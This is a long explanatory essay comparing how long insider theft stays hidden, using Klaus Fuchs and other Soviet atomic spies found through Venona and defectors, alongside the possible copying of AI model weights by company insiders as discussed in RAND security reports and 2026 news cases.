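# How long theft by an insider stays hidden: atomic spies and copied AI model weights

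## What is detection lag, and why compare a spy with a copied file?

Detection lag is the time from the first theft to when the owner learns of the loss. For a stolen painting, it may be one night. When an insider, meaning someone who misuses legitimate access, steals information, the lag can be years, because the owner still has the information and the thief was allowed near it. Soviet espionage against the atomic bomb programmes of the 1940s is a well-documented example. Companies that build advanced AI now hold files that an insider could copy in much the same way.

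Klaus Fuchs was a German theoretical physicist and communist who fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He worked on British nuclear weapons research and then on the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. From 1941 until early 1949 he gave Soviet intelligence what he learned, including methods of separating uranium isotopes and the design of the plutonium bomb. British and American investigators identified him in 1949 with the help of Venona, a US programme that decoded stored Soviet intelligence cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

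In the AI case, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model at great expense, keeps it on servers under its control and sells access to the model's answers. An employee who works on the model could copy the file that holds it and pass the copy to a rival firm or a government. Security specialists call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation without permission.

### What the thief takes

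An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a long calculation. It converts text into numbers, transforms them through many layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in those layers. They start out random, and training adjusts them little by little against a huge body of data until the output is useful, so they hold everything the model has learned. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since superseded. That spending produces a file of weights, which for leading models runs to terabytes, too large to email but small by data-centre standards.

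A thief who has the file needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it, according to RAND. In 2024, the computing power to run the model cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The architecture is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights, and a thief might infer it from the weights' structure.

Copying such a file leaves the original unchanged on the server, and customers can keep using the model. A bank can discover a theft of gold by counting what remains, and a laboratory can discover a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but an inventory of model weights would show nothing missing. The evidence inside the company is a record of the copying, if some system made one and somebody looks at it. Similarly, Fuchs handed over written reports and things he remembered, while the laboratories' own papers stayed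 in their files.

### Four dates

"Discovery" of a theft can refer to any of four events, and they may fall years apart:

- the first theft
- the victim's learning of a loss, perhaps with no idea who caused it
- the identification of the thief
- proof that the victim can use in court or make public

Detection lag is the time between the first theft and the victim learning of the loss. Attribution means establishing who took the material and for whom, and it can take much longer. Proof that can be used in court may never emerge, because evidence from a secret source can convince investigators but be useless to prosecutors. This nearly happened with Fuchs. The British and American governments would not reveal Venona in court, so the case against him rested on his confession.

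A current case at OpenAI has the same kinds of dates, closer together. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 staff found a recording device behind a television in a meeting room that executives used. An engineer was arrested nine days later, on 9 October, and has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private talks. A judge has set the trial for 20 January 2027, so a verdict will come at least sixteen weeks after the discovery. It is less clear when the recording began. The engineer joined the company in July 2025, so if the accusation is right, the lag was at most about fifteen months and may have been far shorter. Detection lag is often hard to measure for this reason, since the victim usually knows exactly when it learned of the theft but has to reconstruct when the theft began.

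A court can also establish who stole files without establishing for whom. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco upheld the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing the company's AI trade secrets, but dismissed the economic espionage charges. The evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to ChinaTechNews' *Federal Judge Reverses Ex-Google Engineer's Conviction in AI Trade Secrets Case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which fell short of proving collusion with a state.

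### Time to use

Whether a detection lag of four years is worse than one of three months depends on the time to use, meaning how long a recipient needs to turn stolen material into a working capability.

For the atomic bomb, that time was long. Fuchs gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a copy of the design about fifty months later, in August 1949. His reports helped Soviet engineers avoid mistakes, but before the test they still had to find uranium, build a reactor to turn some of it into plutonium, extract the plutonium and make the explosive charges that compress it.

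A copied model can run as soon as the recipient loads it on suitable hardware. A recipient that lacks the hardware, or has to write software for an unfamiliar architecture, might need days or weeks, and serving millions of users takes more hardware than running one copy. Even so, the delay is much shorter than the time it takes to build a reactor.

Dividing the detection lag by the time to use lets us compare the two cases. If the ratio is below one, the victim learns of the theft before the recipient can use what was stolen, and so has some time to prepare. If it is above one, the recipient already has the capability when the victim finds out. A lag of three months would have been 6 per cent of the fifty months that the Soviet programme needed, early enough for Washington and London to revise their forecasts of a Soviet bomb. If a rival needs one week to get stolen weights running, the same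 lag is thirteen times the time to use, and the rival has had the model for twelve weeks when the victim finds out.

Fuchs's actual ratio was close to one, because investigators focused on him within weeks of the Soviet test, too late for the warning to be useful. The ratio is about the same whether the lag and the time to use are both counted from his first delivery in 1941 or from his delivery of the bomb design in June 1945.

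The lag alone still matters in one respect, because a spy whom nobody suspects keeps delivering. Fuchs's later reports were more valuable to Moscow than his first ones. A single delivery of model weights is complete, although an undetected insider could come back for the next model. Leading developers replace their best systems within months, which limits the value of the first theft. After a lag of a year or two, the victim could learn of the theft only once the stolen model is out of date and the recipient has already had most of the benefit.

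### Weights and insights

The nearest atomic equivalent of a set of model weights would be a finished bomb that a spy could duplicate without moving it, and nothing Fuchs stole was much like that.

Fuchs's material corresponds to what a more recent RAND report calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, from weights. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and RAND's security scheme bars them from laptops at the second of its five levels and above. Insights are harder to confine because they spread through code, documents, messages and the memories of staff, and some of the most valuable are very compact. Participants in the study's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism,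 the core of most modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

The two also differ in what a thief gains. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", in the words of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An insight can improve every model that its new owner goes on to build, which may make it worth more in the long run, but only an owner with enough computing power, data and engineering talent can act on it. (The division is not perfectly clean, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.)

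Fuchs's reports closely fit the description of insights. They were knowledge, held on paper and in a physicist's head, and were useful only to a state that could gather the uranium, factories and engineers. They were also detailed as insights go. The Soviet Union could copy a particular device from the information it had, much as a rival might follow a complete training recipe, whereas a single clever idea would have left far more to work out.

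Insights can be passed on in many ways and leave little trace, which helps a spy stay hidden. Weights are large files kept in few places, so a developer has a better chance of noticing when someone moves them. The detection lag for stolen weights could therefore be much shorter than Fuchs's eight years. The ratio of lag to time to use could still be far worse, because the time needed to use what was stolen has shrunk even more. A closer modern parallel to Fuchs would be a researcher who spent years describing a company's training methods to a competitor.

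### The public record

No insider theft of a leading developer's current weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. But RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta, in 2023, and to the French company Mistral, in 2024. Meta had shared its model with outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee. Both leaks became known because somebody put the files online.

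Several recent incidents are related to weight theft. OpenAI has found no proof that the engineer in the bugging case took source code or customer data, as Constantin noted. The company also alleges that another former employee sent more than 100 hardware files on an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched it to Apple, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*. In September US security agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation copies a model's ability without its weights, but the copier has to keep sending questions to the victim's own service, which the victim can notice. A small group of outsiders also gained access to Anthropic's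 Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They could question the model but did not have the file, and a developer can cut off that kind of access.

How reassuring the lack of a known theft should be depends on how likely a theft would be to surface. Let *p* be the probability, before considering whether any theft is known, that an insider has stolen such weights, and let *d* be the probability that the public would know by now if it had happened. If no theft is known, the probability that one has happened becomes *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 per cent. The lack of a known theft lowers this to about 2 per cent if nine thefts in ten would have surfaced by now, but only to about 18 per cent if one in ten would have.

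*d* is probably low. A recipient who wants to profit from stolen weights has no motive to publish them, unlike the leakers of 2023 and 2024. The victim may not know about the theft, or may keep quiet to protect an investigation or its share price. Likewise, the public record in 1948 contained nothing about Fuchs's spying, seven years after his first delivery.

Recent lapses at Anthropic, none of them a theft of weights, suggest that a developer can miss serious events on its own systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that contractors used models outside their assigned work through an access route that stayed open for several weeks, and that the company learned of it from an outside tip. In a letter to the company, US Rep. Casar's office complained that an April 2026 incident in its model testing had gone undetected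 for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The leading companies also don't claim to be secure against their own most trusted staff. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that both companies are at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels, the level that should stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 called sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

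However, RAND expected terabytes of weights to be easier to monitor than smaller secrets, and a developer that watches large transfers closely might catch a copy on its way out. This raises the company's chance of learning about a theft much more than the public's.

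## Why did it take until 1949 to identify Klaus Fuchs?

In 1934, seven years before Fuchs first worked on a secret project, a German official told British police that Fuchs was a communist. MI5, the British security service, decided that his politics did not matter. From 1944 the US Army also held copies of encrypted Soviet cables about his deliveries, but American codebreakers needed five years to read them and work out who they were about.

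### Eight years of deliveries

Fuchs joined Britain's atomic project, codenamed Tube Alloys, in 1941 and worked at the University of Birmingham under Rudolf Peierls, another physicist from Germany. The Independent reported that released Venona papers show he was an active Soviet agent in 1941. The National Archives' catalogue entry for one of his MI5 files, *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*, gives 1942 as the year he volunteered. The earlier date is more likely, because *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003) reports that Fuchs's dealings with the Soviet embassy in London began more than a year before January 1943.

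In late 1943 Fuchs went to New York with a group of British scientists. They worked on gaseous diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers. Fuchs gave reports on this work to Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist and Soviet courier. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. In June 1945 he gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb that included sketches and dimensions.

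Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new nuclear research centre. While there, he passed on information about the hydrogen bomb, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He reported at different times to two Soviet services, military intelligence (the GRU) and the civilian service later called the KGB. He broke off contact early in 1949, some months before anyone suspected him.

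### The warnings in MI5's files

The 1934 warning came from the German consul in Bristol, who told the local chief constable that Fuchs had campaigned for the Communist Party in Germany. The claim was true, but it came from the Gestapo, and British officials discounted it as biased. After Fuchs's trial, Prime Minister Clement Attlee said the authorities had looked into the tip and found no support for it, but Reynolds found nothing in the files to show that anyone had looked into it.

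MI5 had several more chances:

- In 1941, before Fuchs began secret work, it asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether he had attracted notice through his politics. The answer was no, and Peierls vouched for him.
- In 1943 Daphne Bosanquet, an MI5 officer, thought it safe to leave him in his job because he had caused no trouble there. She had a two-week check of his mail to go on. Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes objected that such a man would not cause trouble but might well be passing on information.
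- When Fuchs was about to go to the United States, a Major Garrett argued that he would be "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists. In 1944 Garrett advised against telling the Americans about his political leanings.
- In 1946 another officer, Michael Serpell, wrote that Fuchs's political quietness did nothing to reduce the danger. Roger Hollis, who later led MI5, saw no reason to think him a spy.

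In January 1947 MI5 told the Home Office that it would open the mail of both Fuchs and Peierls. This did not expose Fuchs either.

On each occasion MI5 mainly asked whether Fuchs was politically active in Britain. That test could not distinguish a former communist who had lost interest in politics from a communist who had become a spy and was keeping quiet. Hughes and Serpell saw this flaw, and their superiors had no good answer to it.

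Still, none of the warnings was evidence of spying. They were grounds for keeping Fuchs away from secrets, but a rule that excluded everyone with a suspicious background would also have excluded Peierls. He too was a refugee from Germany, and he had a Russian wife and had visited the Soviet Union. MI5 investigated him as well, and he was innocent. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch had written the memorandum on the critical mass of uranium-235 that started the British project and influenced the American one.

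### How the codebreakers read the cables

The evidence that exposed Fuchs came from Soviet telegrams. The US Army had collected copies since 1939 without studying them. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, a schoolteacher until weeks earlier, began work on them at Arlington Hall, the Army codebreakers' headquarters in Virginia. According to a history by the US National Security Agency (NSA), the analysts sorted thousands of telegrams into five cipher systems. They later learned that a different group used each system. Trade officials sent the most telegrams, followed by diplomats, the KGB, the GRU and naval intelligence.

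Soviet clerks encrypted each telegram twice. First they used a codebook to replace words and phrases with numbers. Then they added a random number to each code number. The random numbers came from the pages of a one-time pad. Only the sender and the receiver had copies of the pad, and each page was meant for a single message.

Suppose 0950 stands for "battleship" and the next number on the pad is 3784. The clerk adds them digit by digit without carrying, and sends 3634. An eavesdropper learns nothing from this, because every possible code number could have produced 3634 with some pad number, and all pad numbers are equally likely.

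The protection fails if two messages use the same page. Let *a* and *b* be code numbers at the same position in the two messages, and let *k* be the pad number that both clerks added. Subtracting one intercepted number from the other removes the pad:

(*a* + *k*) − (*b* + *k*) = *a* − *b*

If the second message has 2217 where the first has 0950, the second clerk sends 5991. Digit by digit, 3634 minus 5991 is 8743, and so is 0950 minus 2217. An analyst who guesses that the first message has 0950 at that point can calculate that the second has 2217, then check whether both numbers make sense in context. A correct guess also reveals part of the pad page and makes the neighbouring numbers easier to guess.

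Soviet cipher staff made this mistake when they used some pages twice, probably because of wartime pressure as the German army approached Moscow (Hatch, *Venona*, 2022). They spread the duplicates so well that none of their users noticed. In autumn 1943 Richard Hallock, a peacetime archaeologist, found the first weaknesses in the trade telegrams. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips, Genevieve Feinstein and Lucille Campbell broke into a second system, without knowing that it belonged to the KGB.

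Stripping off the pad numbers left only code numbers, and nobody at Arlington Hall had the codebook. By the summer of 1946 the team had recovered about 2,000 code numbers, half of them doubtful, and knew the meanings of about 20, according to NSA's *The Venona Breakthrough*. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, set out to rebuild the codebook by analysis. He made a first tentative translation of a phrase on 31 July, but within a week his superiors moved him to Bulgarian messages for three months. On 13 December 1946 he worked out how the KGB spelled out English text, which let him read part of a cable about the 1944 presidential election.

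A week later Gardner read the end of a cable that the KGB's New York office had sent on 2 December 1944. It listed 17 scientists working on the atomic bomb, including Enrico Fermi, Niels Bohr and Edward Teller. Fuchs was not on the list, and Gardner could not recover the part of the cable that might have identified the source. American codebreakers now had proof from the KGB's own messages that it had penetrated the Manhattan Project, but they did not have a suspect.

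### From the codebreakers to the FBI

Almost two more years passed before these discoveries led to a regular FBI investigation. Between August 1947 and August 1948, Gardner wrote eleven reports on the codenames in the cables. His superiors were so worried about leaks that the second report went only to the head of the codebreaking agency. Gardner had instructions to keep his results from the Navy, the CIA and even some of the people who prepared the messages for him, according to Benson (1995), an internal NSA history of Venona.

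Around the start of September 1947, Carter Clarke, the deputy head of Army intelligence, told the FBI's liaison officer about the work, probably without his superiors' permission. The FBI sent a list of about 200 codenames it knew from other sources. Benson believed that none of them matched those Gardner had reported. Robert Lamphere, an FBI counterintelligence supervisor, did not formally begin working with Gardner until 19 October 1948. Lamphere then received translations as they were made and sent back what the FBI could find out about the people in them.

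The team was small for the task. In August 1948 a British codebreaker at Arlington Hall reported that seven people were recovering and translating the messages, four of them on the New York traffic, and that Gardner was the only real Russian linguist. According to a rough estimate in NSA's history, each new translation over the life of the programme may have taken up to a year of one person's work.

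### How CHARLES became Fuchs

The KGB used codenames even inside its encrypted cables, so reading a cable seldom revealed who an agent was. Some codenames were easy to identify. KAPITAN was clearly President Roosevelt, and in a few cables an officer proposed a recruit by real name and assigned the codename in the same sentence. For the rest, Gardner and Lamphere had to collect facts about a codename from many cables and look for a person who matched them all. Gardner worked out in April 1948 that ENORMOZ meant the atomic bomb project, when he found it near the real names of two Los Alamos scientists.

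The cables about Fuchs used the codename REST until October 1944, when the KGB changed it to CHARLES. Three facts were especially useful:

- On 15 June 1944 the New York office told Moscow that it had received a report called MSN-12 from REST. The British scientists in New York used the letters MSN for their reports on gaseous diffusion, and Fuchs was the author of number 12.
- In a cable of 16 November 1944 the office described a courier's visit to CHARLES's sister. CHARLES had not gone back to Britain, as the KGB had thought he might, but was at "Camp 2", the KGB's name for Los Alamos.
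- He had also flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister from there. Fuchs had made an official visit to the atomic laboratory in Chicago in late 1944.

Peierls was the obvious alternative. He was the senior British theorist at Los Alamos, and knew about both isotope separation and the design of the plutonium bomb. Both men had worked on diffusion and moved to Los Alamos, but the authorship of MSN-12 and the trip to Chicago, which Fuchs made while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos, were enough to tell them apart.

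The sources disagree by a few weeks about when Fuchs was first identified. Benson dates it to 25 August 1949, based on briefing notes that the head of the Russian section at Arlington Hall wrote at the end of that year. He adds that the codebreakers had read most of the relevant cables in 1948 and 1949. Smithsonian magazine dates the crucial decryption to a few weeks after the Soviet bomb test of 29 August. The notes are better evidence for the first identification, since their author worked on Venona and wrote them within months of the event. British investigators were still confirming the match in September.

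Investigators never identified many of the agents. In June 1950 Lamphere listed 64 codenames that he had identified, at least tentatively, and 206 that he had not. Fuchs was easier to identify than most because few people had his combination of postings, and because he had written numbered reports that investigators could find in an archive.

### Why identification was not proof

By September 1949 MI5 was opening Fuchs's mail and listening to his telephone calls. It needed evidence it could use in public, because Venona had to stay secret and neither British nor American courts would have admitted the cables anyway.

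Apart from the secrecy, the cables had weaknesses as evidence. The translations had gaps, and most relied on comparing just two messages. In September 1948 the head of the codebreaking agency told the Navy that he could not vouch for their absolute reliability. Benson's history opens with a warning that a name in the cables is not certain proof that the person was a spy. A defence lawyer could have stressed these weaknesses and pointed out that Peierls had once seemed to fit the cables too.

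The surveillance found no meetings with Soviet contacts because Fuchs had stopped seeing them months before it began. According to The National Archives, the investigation produced no evidence of his espionage, and the conviction rested entirely on his confession.

William Skardon, an MI5 interrogator, began questioning Fuchs in December 1949. Fuchs had already told Harwell's security officer that his father was moving to East Germany, which gave MI5 a reason to talk to him without mentioning the cables. At first he denied spying. In January 1950, in a hotel in Richmond, he admitted it to a woman he was having an affair with, and about a week later, on 24 January, he confessed to Skardon. After his arrest in February he pleaded guilty, and on 1 March 1950 a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison, as government historians recount in *What's the Context?* (2020). He served nine years, then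 moved to East Germany and worked as a scientist again.

If Fuchs had continued to deny everything, MI5 could have had him removed from Harwell, but a prosecution would have been unlikely. The American physicist Theodore Hall, whose real name appeared in a Venona cable, did not confess and never stood trial.

### Measuring the lag

Because Fuchs spied for so long, the lag depends on the starting date. The table gives the lag from both his recruitment and his delivery of the bomb design in early June 1945.

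| Event | Time since recruitment in 1941 | Time since bomb design, June 1945 | Relation to Soviet test, 29 August 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codename matched to Fuchs, 25 August 1949 | about 8 years | almost 51 months | 4 days before |
| Confession, 24 January 1950 | about 8½ years | almost 56 months | 148 days after |
| Sentence, 1 March 1950 | about 8½ years | almost 57 months | 184 days after |

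Four days' notice was no use, because the Soviet Union had already built the bomb. Investigators learned much more about what Fuchs had given away from his confession, which came almost five months later.

If we count from the cable about MSN-12, sent on 15 June 1944, it took 62 months to identify Fuchs. The codebreakers broke into the KGB's cipher five months after the cable, and Gardner could read meaningful text 25 months later. The FBI formally joined the work 22 months after that. Reading more cables and matching the codename to Fuchs took the last ten months.

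Some of this time was unavoidable, since Gardner had to reconstruct a codebook of 10,000 entries that he had never seen. But the three months on Bulgarian messages and the delay in approaching the FBI were choices. More linguists and earlier help from the FBI might have saved a year or more. Probably no one could have identified Fuchs before June 1945, when he handed over the bomb design. That was a year after the MSN-12 cable and eighteen months before Gardner could read any of the KGB's messages.

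### What Soviet intelligence knew about Venona

Soviet intelligence learned about the codebreaking long before Fuchs's arrest. In late 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a former KGB courier, told the FBI that in 1944 the KGB had acquired limited information about the American effort. The KGB also had an agent at Arlington Hall, William Weisband, a native Russian speaker who had reportedly worked for it since 1934. He returned there from an overseas posting in 1944, and the KGB got back in touch with him early the next year. He worked in the Russian section until 1950 and helped Gardner and others.

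The FBI discovered Weisband's past when it traced a Venona codename to an aircraft worker in California, who named Weisband as his former contact. Weisband denied everything. He served a year in prison for contempt of court, and the government never tried him for espionage.

Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also a Soviet agent, was posted to Washington from 1949 to 1951. While there, he visited Arlington Hall and received summaries of the translations as part of his job. According to The National Archives, one of MI5's files on Fuchs includes a summary, sent by Philby, of the FBI's information about Fuchs.

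The secrecy that kept Venona out of court protected a programme the KGB already knew about. The American and British governments did not know this when they decided how to handle Fuchs. The FBI told the codebreakers about Weisband in April 1950, more than a month after the trial.

Moscow could use the knowledge to change its ciphers, but, as the NSA points out, it could not get its old messages back. The copies were in Virginia, and duplicate pad pages made some of them readable however careful the KGB became afterwards. Soviet military systems did change in 1948, with serious losses for American intelligence, though a US Navy study at the time found no clear evidence that a leak had prompted the change.

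### The part played by luck

Whether the codebreakers could read a stored message depended heavily on when and where it was sent. They eventually read 49 per cent of the KGB's 1944 messages from New York to Moscow, but only 15 per cent of those from 1943 and 1.8 per cent of those from 1942. They read 1.5 per cent of the 1945 messages from Washington. Fuchs worked in New York in the first half of 1944, so the cables about him came from the most readable part of the collection.

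Suppose that identifying an agent requires reading two particular cables, and that the chance of reading one does not depend on whether the other can be read. With the New York figures, the chance of reading both is about 24 per cent for 1944, 2 per cent for 1943 and 0.03 per cent for 1942. In practice the chances were linked, because reused pages could make a whole run of messages readable. Even so, if Fuchs had been posted a year or two earlier, he could easily have remained an unidentified codename.

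Sheila Kerr, a historian at Salford University, told The Independent that without Venona the Soviet networks would have gone on working for years. This is plausible for Fuchs, because MI5 had cleared him repeatedly and he was still running theoretical physics at Harwell. He had broken off contact with the Soviets but could have resumed it.

The codebreakers had much less material from Fuchs's first two years of spying, in Britain. British codebreakers thought the Soviet one-time pad was unbreakable, and John Tiltman, one of their most senior officers, had ordered the diplomatic telegrams they held destroyed because nobody could solve them. The only KGB London messages that they and the Americans could read were a small group from a single week in September 1945.

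## Were other atomic spies found any sooner?

Investigators identified only one of the seven people in the table, the British physicist Alan Nunn May, before the Soviet bomb test. He was discovered in September 1945, about three years after he first passed on secrets and four years before the test. The public did not learn about four of the seven until decades after investigators did. The figures in brackets are measured from the first known betrayal.

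| Spy | First known betrayal | When the authorities suspected or identified the spy | When the public learned | What exposed the spy | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | 1942 | September 1945 (3 years) | March 1946 (4 years) | Defector with documents | Ten-year sentence |
| David Greenglass | Late 1944 or early 1945 | June 1950 (about 5½ years) | June 1950 | Courier's confession | 15-year sentence |
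| Julius Rosenberg | By September 1944 | Codename in 1947, identity in 1950 (almost 6 years) | July 1950 | Greenglass's confession, with support from cables | Death sentence, execution in June 1953 |
| Theodore Hall | October 1944 | 1950 (about 6 years) | 1995 (almost 51 years) | Decoded cable | No charges |
| George Koval | About 1944 | 1950s | 2007 (about 63 years) | Russian state award | No charges; left the US in 1948 |
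| Oscar Seborer | 1945 or earlier | 1954–55 (about 10 years) | 2019 (about 74 years) | FBI informant, then released files | No charges; left the US in 1951 |
| Melita Norwood | By September 1945, perhaps by 1938 | Some knowledge by about 1950, confirmation in 1992 | September 1999 (54 years from 1945) | Defector's archive | No prosecution |

Several of the starting dates are the latest dates by which the spying could have begun. Rosenberg's, for example, is the date of a cable that gave him a new codename. Koval's dates are the least well documented, and the ones in the table are approximate.

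### Nunn May and the defector

Nunn May worked on reactors at a joint British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk in the Soviet military attaché's office in Ottawa, defected with about 100 secret documents, some of which concerned an atomic scientist codenamed Alec. Investigators soon identified Alec as Nunn May, and by 10 September the head of the laboratory had written an estimate of what he could have given away (Brown, 2009, *The Viennese Connection*).

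Gouzenko's papers were recent and readable, and he could explain them. The codebreakers working on the cables about Fuchs had none of these advantages.

Proof took longer. Officials let Nunn May return to London in the hope that he would lead them to other spies. Gouzenko's papers gave the time and place of Nunn May's next meeting with a Soviet agent, outside the British Museum on 7 October, but he missed it. Kim Philby, the Soviet agent inside British intelligence, had seen the papers and told Moscow what was in them. Nunn May later confirmed that someone had warned him but did not say who, according to The Independent's *Alan Nunn May* (2003). When MI5 first questioned him, on 15 February 1946, he denied everything. He confessed five days later, after the interrogators brought up the missed meeting. As with Fuchs, the confession was the only evidence a court would accept.

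Nunn May's 1946 confession was badly incomplete. He admitted to giving general information and two tiny samples of uranium. Shortly before he died in 2003, he said that he had also borrowed secret reports from the laboratory's library. A Soviet agent copied them in Ottawa and gave them back, so none were missing from the library. Brown notes that the theorists in Montreal alone had produced 80 secret reports, which would have been very useful to Soviet reactor designers. The British knew who the thief was within days of the defection, but it was another 57 years before they learned how much he had taken.

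### Greenglass, Rosenberg and Hall

Fuchs's confession in January 1950 gave the FBI a description of his American courier, whom he knew only as "Raymond". Robert Lamphere of the FBI recalled that the description seemed to fit two million American men. On 22 May, Fuchs recognised Harry Gold in a photograph, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Gold confessed and led the FBI to David Greenglass, an Army machinist who had worked at Los Alamos. Greenglass implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer who had recruited him.

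It took investigators almost four months to get from Fuchs to Gold, and about two more to get from Gold to Rosenberg. Codebreakers had found Rosenberg's codename in 1947, in cables that also gave his wife's first name, Ethel, but NSA dates the FBI's final identification of the couple to 1950, when a confession led investigators to them within weeks.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in October 1944 while on leave in New York. The FBI questioned him because a decoded cable contained his real name, but he admitted nothing. Hall had used other couriers, so Gold could not identify him. Hall had also been a suspect in the search for Gold's other contact at Los Alamos, but Smithsonian magazine reports that investigators turned away from him when they identified Greenglass as that contact.

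The government could not prosecute Hall because its only evidence was the Venona cables, according to OSTI's *The Venona Intercepts*, a US Department of Energy history. Hall went on to a career in biophysics, and his spying became public only when the government released the cables in 1995. Russian intelligence had tried to protect him in the early 1990s, when memoirs by former KGB officers described a Los Alamos spy called "Perseus" whose biography did not fit Hall's. Klehr and Haynes (2019) conclude in *Project SOLO and the Seborers* that Perseus never existed.

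### Koval and Seborer

George Koval, an American-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, served in the US Army at atomic plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Dayton, Ohio. He left for the Soviet Union in 1948. The FBI investigated him in the 1950s but kept the investigation secret. His name became widely known only in 2007, when Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous award.

Oscar Seborer, an Army technician, worked at Oak Ridge and then, from 1944 to 1946, at Los Alamos. He left the United States with his brother Stuart in July 1951, when no one was investigating either of them for espionage. The FBI's first hint came in November 1954 from Jack Childs, a communist who was secretly an FBI informant. Childs heard a Canadian party official ask Isidore Needleman, a New York lawyer with Soviet connections, how to spell "Seborer". A year later Needleman wrote on a slip of paper that Oscar had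 given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", showed it to Childs and burned it. (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The story of Oscar Seborer* dates the discovery to 1955, which fits if one counts from the mention of atomic secrets.)

The FBI could not follow this up freely. If agents had questioned the brothers' friends and relatives, Needleman would have guessed that the information came from Childs, one of the bureau's best sources on relations between the American party and Moscow. Agents instead used an old letter from a worried relative as a pretext for a few interviews.

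The public could have learned about Seborer in 2011, when the FBI released tens of thousands of pages of files on the Childs operation. A few dozen of those pages covered him, but no one published his story until Klehr and Haynes did eight years later. They could check it against notes taken from KGB archives and made public in 2009. The notes describe a group that included three brothers, one of whom had been at Los Alamos and supplied information on the bomb.

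What Seborer gave away is still unclear. According to a 1947 KGB message, the group had hardly been used, which is difficult to reconcile with Needleman's claim. Klehr and Haynes suggest that Seborer may have passed information to the GRU before the KGB took over the group in 1945.

The FBI may have seen some of Seborer's or Koval's material much earlier. In 1944 agents secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a GRU officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge that either man could have written. The FBI therefore knew of a leak during the war, but more than 80 years later it is still not known who wrote the notes.

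### Norwood

Melita Norwood was a secretary at a British metals research association that did work for the atomic project. The police nearly caught her in 1938, when they broke up a spy ring at Woolwich Arsenal, according to The Independent's *Espionage*. The KGB sent a cable about her in September 1945, under the codename TINA, but codebreakers could not read any of the KGB's messages until 1946. The newspaper is therefore wrong to state that British and American agencies knew of TINA in 1945.

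In October 1999 the Home Secretary told Parliament that MI5's knowledge of Norwood spanned half a century (Hansard, 1999). MI5 received confirmation in 1992, when the defector Vasili Mitrokhin brought notes on KGB files to Britain, but it still did not make her name public. A book based on the notes called her only by another codename, HOLA, and Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, credited the BBC journalist David Rose with working out who she was. Norwood then admitted what she had done and said she did not regret it. After the case, MI5 agreed to send the government's law officers all material relevant to possible prosecutions for a trial period of one year (Hansard, 2000).

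### What exposed the spies

Of the eight spies, including Fuchs, defectors exposed Nunn May and Norwood, decoded cables exposed Fuchs and Hall, confessions by other spies exposed Greenglass and Rosenberg, and an informant exposed Seborer. The public learned about Koval from Russia's own announcement. In seven of the eight cases, the decisive information came from the Soviets or from people who worked with them, and none of it came from a search of the spy's workplace.

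Security staff sometimes came close to catching a spy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, noticed that Nunn May had visited a Chicago laboratory four times in 1944, and asked the British to look again at the arrangement. James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, interviewed him and reported in January 1945 that he was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed", at about the time Soviet intelligence was reactivating him. In August 1945 Lona Cohen, one of Hall's couriers, was leaving New Mexico when she found agents searching train passengers. She hid Hall's papers in a box of tissues and got a policeman to hold it while she pretended to look for her ticket.

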